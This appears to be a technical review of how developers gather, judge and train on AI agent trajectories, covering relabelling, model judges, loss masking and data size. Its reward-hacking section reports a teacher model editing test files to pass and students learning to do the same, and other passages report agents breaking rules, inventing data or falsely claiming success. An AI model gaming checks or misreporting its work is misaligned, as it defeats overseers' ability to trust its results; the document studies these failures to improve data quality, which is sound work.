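An agent that fails at its assigned task may have succeeded at another. If the shop agent looks up the order but never gets to the refund step, the attempt is still a good demonstration of how to find a delivery date. The developer can replace the instruction with one that fits what the agent did.

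In *NNetNav*, Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected demonstrations without starting from an instruction. A model with an invented persona explored a website, and every four steps the team used a different prompt to have the same model describe the steps so far as a task. If no sensible description fitted, the attempt ended. Otherwise, the team saved the task and the steps as a demonstration and let the model continue. Every task found this way is possible on the site, whereas a model that invents tasks from the home page may produce some that the site does not support.

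Wandering involves many unnecessary steps, so Murty and colleagues had the model choose a new action at each point to suit the new task. They did not run these new actions, so the next observation in the record still follows from the original action. Even so, training on the demonstrations raised a small Llama model's score on WebArena from 1.0% to 16.3%.

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hindsight Supervised Learning, which relabels the student's own attempts while it trains. After each training update, the student makes 18 attempts. A larger model lists every goal that each attempt achieved, including goals reached on the way to a success, and marks which actions contributed to each goal. In one example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet instead puts a mug on the fridge, and the attempt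 becomes a demonstration of that task.

Training on a relabelled demonstration minimises

−(1/T) Σ mₜ log π(aₜ | h′ₜ)

where T is the number of actions, h′ₜ is the history with the new goal in place of the old one, and mₜ is 1 for actions that contributed and 0 for the rest. The student therefore reads its detours but does not learn to repeat them. This loss has a weight of 30%, and the loss on ordinary demonstrations has the other 70%.

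The method also favours long and efficient demonstrations. If n of the T actions contributed, the chance of drawing the demonstration for training is proportional to (n/T)^0.8 × n. A demonstration with eight useful actions out of ten is about 12 times as likely to be drawn as one with two.

Relabelling raised the success rate of a student with only one billion parameters from 78.4% to 97.8% in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms. With 800 ordinary demonstrations instead of more than 3,200, the student still reached 83.6%, but only 58.2% without the masking of irrelevant actions. The gain in WebShop was much smaller, from 63.8 to 67.0 points, probably because each attempt there can achieve only one goal.

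The larger model could relabel demonstrations accurately without being good at the tasks itself, evidently because recognising what an agent did is easier than doing it. Li and colleagues checked 200 relabelled demonstrations by hand and found 180 correct, although the model succeeded in 20.9% of the unfamiliar rooms when it acted as the agent. However, relabelling has its own bias towards easy tasks, since an agent achieves simple goals by accident more often than difficult ones. Tasks that involve examining an object made up less than 5% of the relabelled data, and a student trained with 800 ordinary demonstrations had its lowest success rate on them, about 55%.

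### People and models as sources

Models are not always a cheaper source of demonstrations than people. OpenCUA's human recordings cost about $1.45 each, including the written reasoning. Yang and colleagues capped each of Claude's attempts at $2, and 36% succeeded, so each trajectory they kept could have cost up to about $5.50. But those trajectories were software repairs, for which a programmer would have charged far more.

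Student models often learn more easily from model-made trajectories than from human ones, as Gupta and colleagues found by comparing both on the same tasks. *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) reports a larger gap. Training on 93,000 model-made trajectories brought a 7-billion-parameter agent to 45.0% on OSWorld, 18.7 points above its starting score and 35 points above its score after training on OpenCUA's human recordings. These figures imply that training on the human recordings lowered the agent's score from about 26% to 10%. The cause is more likely a mismatch between this agent and the data's format than poor demonstrators, because OpenCUA's own recipe improved its student models with similar recordings. The model-made set was also four times as large as the human one.

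Human demonstrations include some actions that model-generated ones lack. Gupta and colleagues' human workers dragged objects and scrolled within one panel of a page, which never happened in the synthetic trajectories. But a model trained on both human and synthetic trajectories almost always scrolled the whole page, so a few human examples may have little effect when most of the training data is synthetic. Online tutorials are another source of varied human demonstrations. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, trained a model to infer the mouse or keyboard action between two consecutive screenshots, and used it to turn 53,000 tutorial videos covering 69 applications into trajectories.

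A student usually ends up below its teacher, as the results for software repair and WebArena show, but this is not a fixed limit. When the developer keeps only successes, the student copies the teacher's behaviour in the attempts that went well:

P(a | h, success) = π_teacher(a | h) × P(success | h, a) / P(success | h)

Suppose the teacher reads the refund policy in half its attempts, and succeeds in 90% of those and 30% of the rest. If only the successful attempts are kept, three-quarters of them will include reading the policy, so the student learns to read it more often than the teacher did. In WebShop, a student trained only on GPT-4's successes reached 46.4%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4. The gain comes from keeping only attempts that pass the check, so there is none on tasks where the teacher never succeeds.

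Distillation can also break a contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing ones, although distillation is common and not in itself illegal, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

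## What makes a trajectory good enough to copy

Developers have to decide which attempts the student should copy, whether those attempts come from people, programs or a teacher model. Many look only at the outcome because a script can check it easily, but an attempt with a correct outcome can still include steps that aren't worth copying.

### Six standards

A developer could require a trajectory to reach the right outcome, take sound steps, stay within rules and permissions, waste no effort, include reasoning that matches the actions, and depend only on what the student will be able to see. Each row below changes one thing in the good refund trajectory, which ends with $80 of store credit in the database.

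| What happens instead | Standard it fails | Database at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The refund tool is out of order, so the agent tells the customer and passes the case to a colleague | Right outcome | No credit |
| The agent mistypes the order number, gets an error and corrects it | Sound steps | Correct |
| The agent issues the credit without asking the customer | Rules and permissions | Correct |
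| The agent looks up the same order six times | No waste | Correct |
| The agent writes that a card refund is still possible, then offers store credit | Reasoning that matches the action | Correct |
| The agent opens order 48213, although nobody has given it that number | Only what the student can see | Correct |

A script that checks the database rejects the attempt with the broken tool and accepts all the others. The rejected attempt may still be worth copying, because the agent did everything it could and told the customer the truth. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) therefore gives each attempt two scores. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task, and the outcome score records whether a reasonable user would consider it done. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall can get full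 marks for process and still fail on outcome.

The other faults do different amounts of damage. Looking up an order six times wastes a few seconds, but a student that learns to skip the question will give store credit to customers who never agreed to it. Opening the right order without having its number does no harm in the recording, but it can only teach the student to make up order numbers. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026), a test of how well models judge computer-use trajectories, counts an attempt as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify its answer through the environment, even when the answer is correct.

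Attempts with the right outcome often break other standards. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to check three models' attempts at τ-bench's shop and airline tasks for broken rules, false statements about the rules, claims of actions the agent had not taken, invented data, ignored wishes and unanswered questions. Between 27% and 78% of the attempts that τ-bench had scored as successes contained at least one of these violations. When violations counted as failures, the share of tasks that a model completed on all four tries fell from 18–58% to 2–24%. These figures depend on the judgement of GPT-5, which was also one of the three models under review.

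The severity of violations matters as much as their frequency. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found a procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). But the study's example of a violation that the score ignores is messaging the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude did in 128 of 140 attempts. The benchmark's protocol forbids this, but a customer would hardly mind. A developer who rejected every attempt with a violation would lose most of the data, much of it over formatting.

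### Checking by script, model and hand

Scripts can check more than the final state. For the refund, a script could confirm that the customer replied between the offer and the refund, count repeated lookups, and search the earlier observations for every order number, date and price that the agent uses. It would be hard to write a script that determines whether "I suppose so" counts as agreement, or whether the agent's reasoning supports its action.

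Outcome scripts tend to be too strict. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 attempts at web tasks. Of the attempts that the benchmarks' own scripts accepted, 83.8% were successful by the experts' labels, but the scripts accepted only 55.9% of all successful attempts. One script rejected a full sentence that gave the expected answer, "Acadia National Park".

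*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar pattern on OSWorld-Verified. Reviewers found no failures among the attempts that the scripts had accepted, but about 35 successes among those the scripts had rejected. In one of these successes, the agent had used typed commands instead of the graphical interface. Such errors make the training data less varied as well as smaller, because the remaining attempts use only the methods that the script's author thought of.

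Model judges are more flexible but also more lenient. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, and at least 30% of the attempts each one accepted were failures. The judges often accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. In one case, a user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge described it as purchased. The judges were much worse at spotting side effects. One based on GPT-4o mini was right only about 7% of the time when it flagged a possible side effect.

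Newer models have the same bias. The *OSReward* study, from July 2026, compared 27 judges with human verdicts on 1,019 trajectories and found that the judges accepted failed attempts far more often than they rejected successful ones. On 284 hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%, close to chance. Human annotators had disagreed on most of these cases, so the figures aren't typical of the whole set. The most accurate judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were too expensive to use on millions of attempts.

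The choice of trajectories to copy depends heavily on how the judge works. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier writes its criteria before it reads the attempt, because a model that does both at once tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. It then selects the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and scores the attempt with and without them, which exposes claims by the agent that the screenshots do not support. A separate pass checks for side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping basket.

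The verifier accepted 1% of the failures among 140 attempts that the team labelled, and 8% of the failures among 106 that outside annotators labelled. The 8% is the better guide because the team had used the 140 attempts to develop the verifier. Two older judges accepted between 22% and 60% of failures. But the verifier rejected nearly a third of the real successes.

A judge can also check evidence outside the recording. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can open files, query databases and take new screenshots after the agent has finished. It treats the agent's statement that the task is complete as a claim to check. In the refund example, it would check whether the $80 had reached the customer's account. It gives no verdict when the evidence is inconclusive, which happened in 18% to 30% of cases. In three test environments, it accepted 5% to 14% of failed attempts,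 while a judge that saw only the recording accepted 15% to 28%. It also rejected about 80% of false reports of success.

Another system with the same name, *VeriCUA* (2026), replays the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment before its verifier runs. Replaying them shows whether the actions reliably produce the result or the agent was lucky. This works better for software with a fixed starting state than for conversations, because a customer may answer differently the second time.

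These error rates are usually measured against human review, but people make mistakes too. In AgentRewardBench, two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the attempts they both labelled. When Rosset and colleagues showed their outside annotators the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed about one outcome judgement in six, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but the direction of the changes suggests that people also overlook failures.

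Careful review is also slow. For *OSReward*, three people labelled each trajectory and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. This took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per trajectory in the final set, which is about eight times as long as OpenCUA's annotators needed to record a task.

### How many bad attempts get through

An error rate for a check is not the same as the share of bad trajectories in the training set. Let g be the share of attempts that are good, t the share of good attempts that pass the check, and f the share of bad attempts that pass. The bad share of the accepted set is then

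(1 − g)f / [gt + (1 − g)f]

Suppose 40% of attempts are good, and the check passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 380 good ones and 30 bad ones, so about 7.3% (30/410) of the accepted attempts are bad. Real judges do worse, as the table shows by applying their measured rates to the same mix of attempts.

| Check | Good attempts passed | Bad attempts passed | Bad share of accepted set |
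| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustrative check | 95% | 5% | 7.3% |
| WebJudge, an older judge that Rosset and colleagues tested on web tasks | 88% | 40% | 41% |
| Universal Verifier, same tasks | 69% | 8% | 15% |
| Judge that sees only the recording, OSWorld | 75% | 28% | 36% |
| Verifier that inspects files and databases, OSWorld | 71% | 14% | 23% |

The OSWorld rows probably overstate the judge's leniency. They compare its verdicts with those of the benchmark's own scripts, which reject some real successes, so the judge may have been right to accept some of the trajectories the scripts rejected.

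Bad trajectories also make up a larger share of those accepted on hard tasks, because fewer attempts are good. At Claude's success rates on the easy and hard tasks in SWE-smith (58.6% and 17.0%), 3.6% of the trajectories that pass the illustrative check would be bad on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. Retrying failed tasks makes this worse. If the teacher cannot do a task at all and the developer runs 20 attempts, the chance that at least one bad attempt passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the check's errors are independent.

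### Reward hacks that passed the test

The harm done by a small share of bad trajectories depends on what the model learns from them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied *reward hacking*, which means passing the check without doing what the task was meant to achieve. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must use each of several numbers once to reach a target. The model receives two program files, one for its answer and one containing the test, and it can edit both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The researchers used a separate arithmetic check, which played no part in training, to count the hacks exactly.

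The teacher was o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It made about 16,000 attempts, and the researchers followed common practice by keeping all those that passed the test. Of the 15,599 they kept, just under 190 (1.2%) were hacks. The model had not been asked to cheat, but it occasionally did so when it could not find a solution, for example by changing the test to accept any answer.

The researchers trained small open models on this set and then put them through RL on new puzzles, with a reward for passing the test and a smaller requirement on format. For comparison, they gave eight models the same RL without demonstrations. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

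Models that had copied the demonstrations almost never hacked at the start of RL, so a developer testing them at that point would have seen little wrong. The susceptible ones then found the loophole, some within about 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had hacked without demonstrations, reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90%. In its final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the puzzles when it always chose its most probable output. Both models also became worse at solving the puzzles properly.

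Not every model was susceptible. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest differences in earlier training as a cause but did not test this.

To find out whether some models had simply seen too few hacks, the researchers built training sets of 2,000 trajectories each, with hacks making up 5%, 10% or 20%. All three small models they tested started hacking earlier when the share of hacks was higher. Llama 3.2 3B, which had largely resisted before, reached a hacking rate of about 80% with each mixture. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at about 40% and Qwen2.5-3B at about 19%. Both reached between 45% and 52% with 10% or 20% hacks.

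For Llama 3.2 3B, the proportion of hacks seems to have mattered more than the number. The 5% set contained 100 hacks, fewer than the original set, but had a much stronger effect. The result for Qwen2.5-3B is harder to interpret, because the instruction-tuned version of that model hacked about 60% of puzzles after RL with no demonstrations.

When the researchers removed every hack from the original set and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout RL. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. This is the clearest evidence that the hacks were responsible, rather than SFT itself, because the two runs differed only in the hacks.

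The demonstrations also seem to have influenced how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always tampered with the test, as the teacher had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through RL alone, changed the puzzle to fit an answer it could reach. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The behaviour carried over to other tasks. The researchers let the models see some of the tests in HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Hacks, such as returning the expected answers without computing them, made up 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions before this training and 38% after SFT and RL. A small model judged which solutions were hacks, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

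Khalifa and colleagues also tried to correct the problem during RL. Telling the model not to tamper suppressed the hacking but badly hurt its performance on the puzzles, which fell to zero under the stricter wording. Taking away part of the reward for hacks worked better, but it requires detecting hacks in every attempt, whereas cleaning the demonstrations requires a reliable check only once, before training.

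All the students in this study had at most eight billion parameters, and the true answer was easy to compute. The shop has no exact way to check its trajectories. If the agent skips getting the customer's agreement in 1% of the accepted trajectories, the developer can remove them only after someone thinks to look for that fault.

### Should a demonstration contain mistakes?

Demonstrations should not contain reward hacks, but researchers disagree about whether they can contain honest mistakes. The strict view is that every step should be correct, because a model trained to copy a mistyped order number becomes slightly more likely to mistype one itself. Earlier projects asked annotators for flawless recordings.

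Wang and colleagues, who built OpenCUA, reply that flawless recordings limit a model's ability to detect and recover from errors. Pomerleau's network had a similar problem, because the driver never showed it how to steer back to the centre of the road. OpenCUA therefore accepts recordings with mistakes and leaves only the wrong steps out of the training objective. Both sides agree that the student shouldn't copy the mistake, but they disagree about whether it should stay in the history the student is given when it learns the correction.

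OpenCUA offers only indirect evidence on this point. Wang and colleagues conjecture that reflective reasoning raised the success rate by improving self-correction, but their experiment did not compare recordings with and without mistakes. The trained models were still poor at noticing their own errors. Raising the step limit from 50 to 100 improved OpenCUA-32B's score by less than one point, and agents often spent the extra steps repeating the same actions.

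JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same idea to failed attempts. The team read 20 failed attempts from SWE-smith and judged that at most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction. The rest were harmless or useful, such as steps that found the relevant file. A second model, the critic, reads each failed attempt once and labels every step as good, unnecessary, a mistake or a recovery. Training then masks the mistakes from the loss but keeps them in the history.

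The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on different mixtures and ran each experiment seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed attempts | 27.7% |
| 5,000 failed and 5,000 successful attempts | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed attempts, mistakes masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful attempts | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful attempts and 5,000 failed ones with mistakes masked | 32.2% |

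Training on failed attempts alone produced most of the improvement, evidently because they show a weak model how a strong one uses the tools. This counts against treating the outcome as the main standard, at least for a student that starts so low. The results also support the strict view, since adding unmasked failures to the successes lowered the score from 30.9% to 28.5%. Masking the mistakes in the same mixture raised it to 32.2%, only 1.3 points better than using successes alone, with twice as many trajectories.

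The method relies on the critic, which JetBrains Research notes can leave harmful steps in if it is too lenient or remove useful ones if it is too strict. The step that caused a failure is also hard to find, because it may come long before anything visibly goes wrong. In *CUADebug* (2026), a study of failed computer-use attempts, a purpose-built diagnostic system using Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified both the step and the type of error in only 19.4% of cases, up from 11.1% with a plain prompt. JetBrains Research's critic has an easier task, since it can help without identifying the exact cause.

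In *ATLaS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also leave out most of the correct steps. They argue that a model can already manage the routine parts of a task, and that copying them ties it too closely to the expert's habits. GPT-4o selects at most 30% of the steps in each expert trajectory as critical, choosing those where the expert makes a plan, notices key information, takes a decisive action or corrects itself. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the whole trajectory but learns to produce only the critical steps. The table gives average scores on ten kinds of task that appeared in training and four that did not.

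| Steps in the training objective | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| 30%, chosen by GPT-4o as critical | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| 30%, chosen at random | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| 30%, from the steps GPT-4o did not choose | 56.2 | 29.9 |

GPT-4o's choice of steps clearly helped on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar ones, training on a random 30% of steps worked almost as well as training on GPT-4o's selection, so the small gain over full trajectories may come from copying fewer steps rather than the right ones. Training only on the steps GPT-4o did not select worked poorly, which suggests that it did identify the less useful ones.

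Chen and colleagues define a critical step by its effect on the final score, which could be a problem for rules the score doesn't cover. In the refund example, asking for the customer's agreement doesn't affect a score based only on the database. A selector that follows the definition closely could leave that step out of training, even though the demonstration was correct and the developer included it to teach that step.

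## How a model is trained on a trajectory

A language model writes an action one token at a time, so the behaviour cloning *objective*, the quantity that training minimises, has a term for each token. A developer can leave a step out of training by setting the terms for that step's tokens to zero.

### The objective

The training software first turns the whole trajectory into one string of tokens, x₁ to x_N, with the instruction, reasoning, tool calls and tool results in their original order. Training then minimises

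L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ mᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all N tokens. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The term p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the recording, given everything before it. The *mask* mᵢ is 1 for the agent's reasoning and actions and 0 for instructions, tool results and the customer's messages. M is the number of tokens with a mask of 1, which makes L an average. Some developers minimise the total instead.

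In step 4 of the refund, the agent calls a tool to issue the store credit, and the tool confirms it. Suppose the call has three tokens and the confirmation has one.

| Token | Written by | Probability | Mask | Contribution to the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| issue refund | Agent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| store credit | Agent | 0.8 | 1 | 0.22 |
| $80 | Agent | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| confirmed | Refund tool | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

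The total loss is about 1.02 and the mean is 0.34. The student's chance of writing the whole call correctly is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%, which equals e raised to the power of minus the total loss. Training raises the score of each counted token in proportion to 1 − p, so it raises the first token's score the most, because p is lowest there.

The student predicts each token from the recorded tokens before it, even where it would have generated different ones. If it gives a card refund a higher probability than "store credit" at the second token, training lowers that probability, but the student still predicts the third token from the recorded "store credit". The software can therefore compute the loss for every token in one pass, without running the agent or the shop.

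### Masking and its failures

If the confirmation in the table counted towards the loss, it would add 2.30, more than twice as much as the agent's whole call. The student would spend much of its training learning to write the refund tool's output. At step 1, it would learn to make up a delivery date after looking up an order. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) warns that such a student invents page contents and confirmation screens while its loss falls smoothly.

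Most developers therefore mask tool results. *AgentMath* (2025) masks the output of a code interpreter. *FaithEyes* (2026), on agents that use code to examine images, also masks the deliberately wrong tool call that comes before the correct one in some demonstrations.

The opposite error leaves the agent's actions untrained, and Verma describes a case with the Qwen3.5 models. A widely used training library finds the agent's text by looking for markers in the chat template, the file that lays out a conversation as tokens. Qwen3.5's template has no such markers, so the library either stops with an error or returns a mask of zeros, in which case the run continues but the model learns nothing. Verma recommends checking that the mask is as long as the token string and contains at least one 1, and then reading a decoded example to see which words the model will be trained on.

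A partly wrong mask is harder to notice. If it excludes the tool calls from training but not the reasoning, the student learns to write that it will issue store credit, but not how to issue it. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) measures a related failure in a different kind of training, where a teacher model gives feedback on the student's own attempts. When the mask excluded only the markers around each tool call, 4,424 of 15,441 calls (29%) contained invalid code. When it excluded the contents of the calls as well, only 33 of 11,905 did.

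The usual rule about tool results has also met a challenge. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, gave tool results a weight λ in place of a mask of 0. With A for the set of agent tokens and O for the set of observation tokens, their objective is

L_λ(θ) = −[Σ_A log p_θ + λ Σ_O log p_θ] / (|A| + λ|O|)

Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary objective, which masks observation tokens, and setting it to 1 counts them in full. Two small Qwen models were trained on 50,000 trajectories of command-line work and tested on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% of tasks per attempt with the mask and 4.4% without it. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 9.2% with the mask and 7.9% without it.

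After identical RL, the smaller model reached 5.6% with masked observations and 7.2% without masking. The larger model did slightly worse per attempt without masking (11.0% against 12.3%), but solved 24 different tasks when given 16 attempts at each, compared with 21 with masking. Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary SFT made the models worse at predicting what a command would do than before training. The three-task difference is small, but the result suggests that masking discards something useful.

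It also conflicts less with Verma's warning than it appears to, because agent software normally stops the model at the end of a tool call and inserts the real result. A student that can predict results will therefore rarely invent them, though it may do so if it fails to end its call properly.

Counting observations in the loss is riskier during RL, when the student's own commands determine what it sees. *ECHO* (2026) reports that with a weight of 0.2 on observations, the model in some runs collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict and useless. *Antares* (2026), which studies agents that look for security flaws in code, reports better results from training the model's internal representation of an observation than from training it to predict the observation's exact words, most of which are specific to one project.

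### Choices that change the result

Besides choosing the right mask, a developer has to decide how much each trajectory counts. If the software averages the loss over all the unmasked tokens in a batch, a trajectory with 5,000 of them has ten times the influence of one with 500. Averaging within each trajectory first gives the two equal influence, but then each token in the shorter one counts ten times as much. Giving long trajectories more weight helps if they are long because the task was hard, but hurts if they are long because the agent repeated steps, such as looking up the same order six times.

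The loss is similarly imbalanced within a trajectory. If the agent writes 300 tokens of reasoning before a 20-token tool call, the call makes up about 6% of the loss for that step, and the choice between card and store credit may be a single token.

The order of training can matter too. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on short software repairs before long ones, using length as a rough measure of difficulty. They also masked steps that had caused errors. Together the two changes raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 48.8% to 52.6%.

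**History.** The software can present a trajectory as one conversation and train the model on every agent turn in it, or split it into separate examples, each containing one action and the full history before it. Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, found similar results from both but much faster training with whole conversations. Separate examples take longer because they repeat the early steps. If a trajectory has T turns of equal length, the separate examples contain (T + 1)/2 times as much text, which is three times as much for the five-step refund and about 32 times for a 64-turn software repair.

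Each step still needs a separate training example if the deployed agent deletes its earlier reasoning to save space. The student has to learn step 4 from a history that omits the reasoning from step 3, even though that reasoning was a target in the example for step 3.

A long trajectory may exceed the length limit for training. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) drew on trajectories of successful software repairs that averaged about 47,000 tokens, but the training setup allowed 32,768, so many of them cannot have fitted whole. If the training software cuts the end, the student gets no training on how to finish. If it cuts the beginning, it may remove the delivery date that justified the store credit, and the student learns to offer credit without a reason.

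Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, avoid long histories by training the student to keep a short written summary of its progress. The student chooses each action based on the current subtask, the latest observation and that summary. After SFT and RL, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 97% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. However, the summary must include whatever later steps will need, such as the delivery date in the refund example.

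**Format.** A teacher's trajectories come in the teacher's own layout, so the developer has to convert them to the student's. The server that later runs the student must also be able to parse the student's tool calls. If the student learned to write calls with XML tags and the server is set up for JSON, another format for structured data, a refund command will not be carried out even if it was the right choice. Verma advises sending one real request through the finished system before release, because tests of the model alone will not reveal the mismatch.

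**General data.** Training on a narrow set of tasks can damage a model's other abilities. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues trained Ministral 3-8B on three types of household task. It then solved 98.6% of new tasks of those types, but only 34.4% of tasks of three other types. To reduce this risk, developers often mix ordinary instructions, mathematics and code into the demonstrations, though too much of this general data leaves less training for the agent's own tasks.

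Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues instead placed two related demonstrations in the model's input during both training and use. The success rate on the unfamiliar types rose to 88.5%, with almost no loss on the familiar ones. The method still needs a few demonstrations of each new type when the agent meets it, so the student had learned to rely on examples.

**Passes over the data.** Zhang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for one pass, Zhen and colleagues for five, and Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues for up to 50 in some runs. The amount of training also depends on the size of the collection. Thirty passes over 2,300 trajectories mean training on 69,000 trajectories, counting repeats, which is not far from one pass over 50,000. Repetition does make the model more likely to memorise particular wording. The usual safeguard is to stop when the loss on held-out demonstrations begins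 to rise, but this often fails for agents.

### Lower loss and better agents

The best-known warning against judging an agent by how well it predicts expert actions comes from the 2024 paper *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*. Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on successful attempts by two larger models and tested them on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in a web browser. They varied the learning rate between copies, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. The copy that was worst at predicting the larger models' actions performed best on new versions of familiar tasks.

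One model got worse as training went on. It performed best after 5,120 examples. In its attempts after 10,240, it had stopped writing out its reasoning, and on one type of task it always began by clicking the element that the prompt used as an example.

Suppose a refund demonstration has 100 tokens that count toward the loss, and one of them determines whether the refund goes to the customer's card or to store credit.

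| | Probability of each of 99 routine tokens | Probability of "store credit" | Mean loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student A | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.105 |

Student A has the lower loss because it predicts the expert's phrasing better, but it usually issues the wrong refund. Student B's loss may be higher only because it chooses different polite words. The loss also doesn't measure what a student does after making a mistake.

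Later work supports the warning. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for 50 passes over the data and tested it on real tasks every five passes. Its success rate often kept rising after the held-out loss had started to increase. On unfamiliar task types, several runs did best near the end of training. One likely reason is that the agent always chose its most probable token. An overconfident model incurs a high loss whenever the expert uses an unexpected token (a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9), but its behaviour changes only if its most probable token changes.

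*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) helps to explain why loss can still look like a good guide. The study trained four kinds of model to control a robot arm. With more demonstrations, validation loss (the error on held-out recordings) fell and success rose. One model went from 1 success in 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100. But among versions trained on the same demonstrations, loss had no relation to success, so developers should not use it to choose between them.

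Running the agent to measure improvement can be uninformative when the model is weak. Han's 7-billion-parameter model would have solved about 1% of SWE-bench Verified, and detecting an improvement of one percentage point would have taken more than 3,000 problems per version. Han used held-out loss instead, and checked it by comparing the first actions of four versions with the expert's. The lower a version's loss, the closer its wording was to the expert's. This is evidence of better imitation, which the loss already measures, but the version with the lowest loss was not the best at naming the right file.

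### How many demonstrations?

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few excellent demonstrations are enough. The researchers collected 78 requests for software development and research work, 60 from real projects and 18 that GPT-5 wrote from changes to public code. Four doctoral students worked through each request with GPT-5 until they completed it. The trajectories average 42,400 tokens, and the longest has 152,000.

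Training on carefully selected trajectories raised the AgencyBench score of GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, from 45.1% to 73.5%. The model scored 47.8% when trained instead on 10,000 examples from another collection. Xiao and colleagues conclude that agents need carefully selected training data rather than more of it.

The comparison cannot establish that, because the two collections differ in tasks, sources and tools as well as size. It shows only that 78 well-matched demonstrations can beat 10,000 poorly matched ones. AgencyBench also has only ten tasks, one of which is to build a browser version of the board game Gomoku, from a basic board up to an advanced computer opponent. The paper's example of a good request describes almost the same project. If that request was among the 78, one of the ten tasks tested the model on a project very similar to one it had trained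 on.

The gains elsewhere were much smaller. The average of the seven other scores that Xiao and colleagues report rose from 42.1 to 45.6 when the model had the command-line tools used in training, and from 48.7 to 50.0 without them.

The results are different in studies that vary the amount of data from a single source. Three such studies, *SWE-Dev* (2025), *SWE-Master* (2026) and *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), trained student models to repair software.

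| Study | Demonstrations | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *SWE-Dev* | 574 to 16,639 | 13.0% to 22.8% |
| *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* | 4,000 to 150,000 | 42.1% to 49.1% |
| *SWE-Master* | 0 to 60,000 | 6.2% to 57.8% |

The rows use different models and agent software, so they are not comparable with one another. In each row, success rises with more data, but more and more slowly. Each doubling of the data added about two points on average in the first row and 1.3 in the second, and the curve in the third began to flatten after 48,000.

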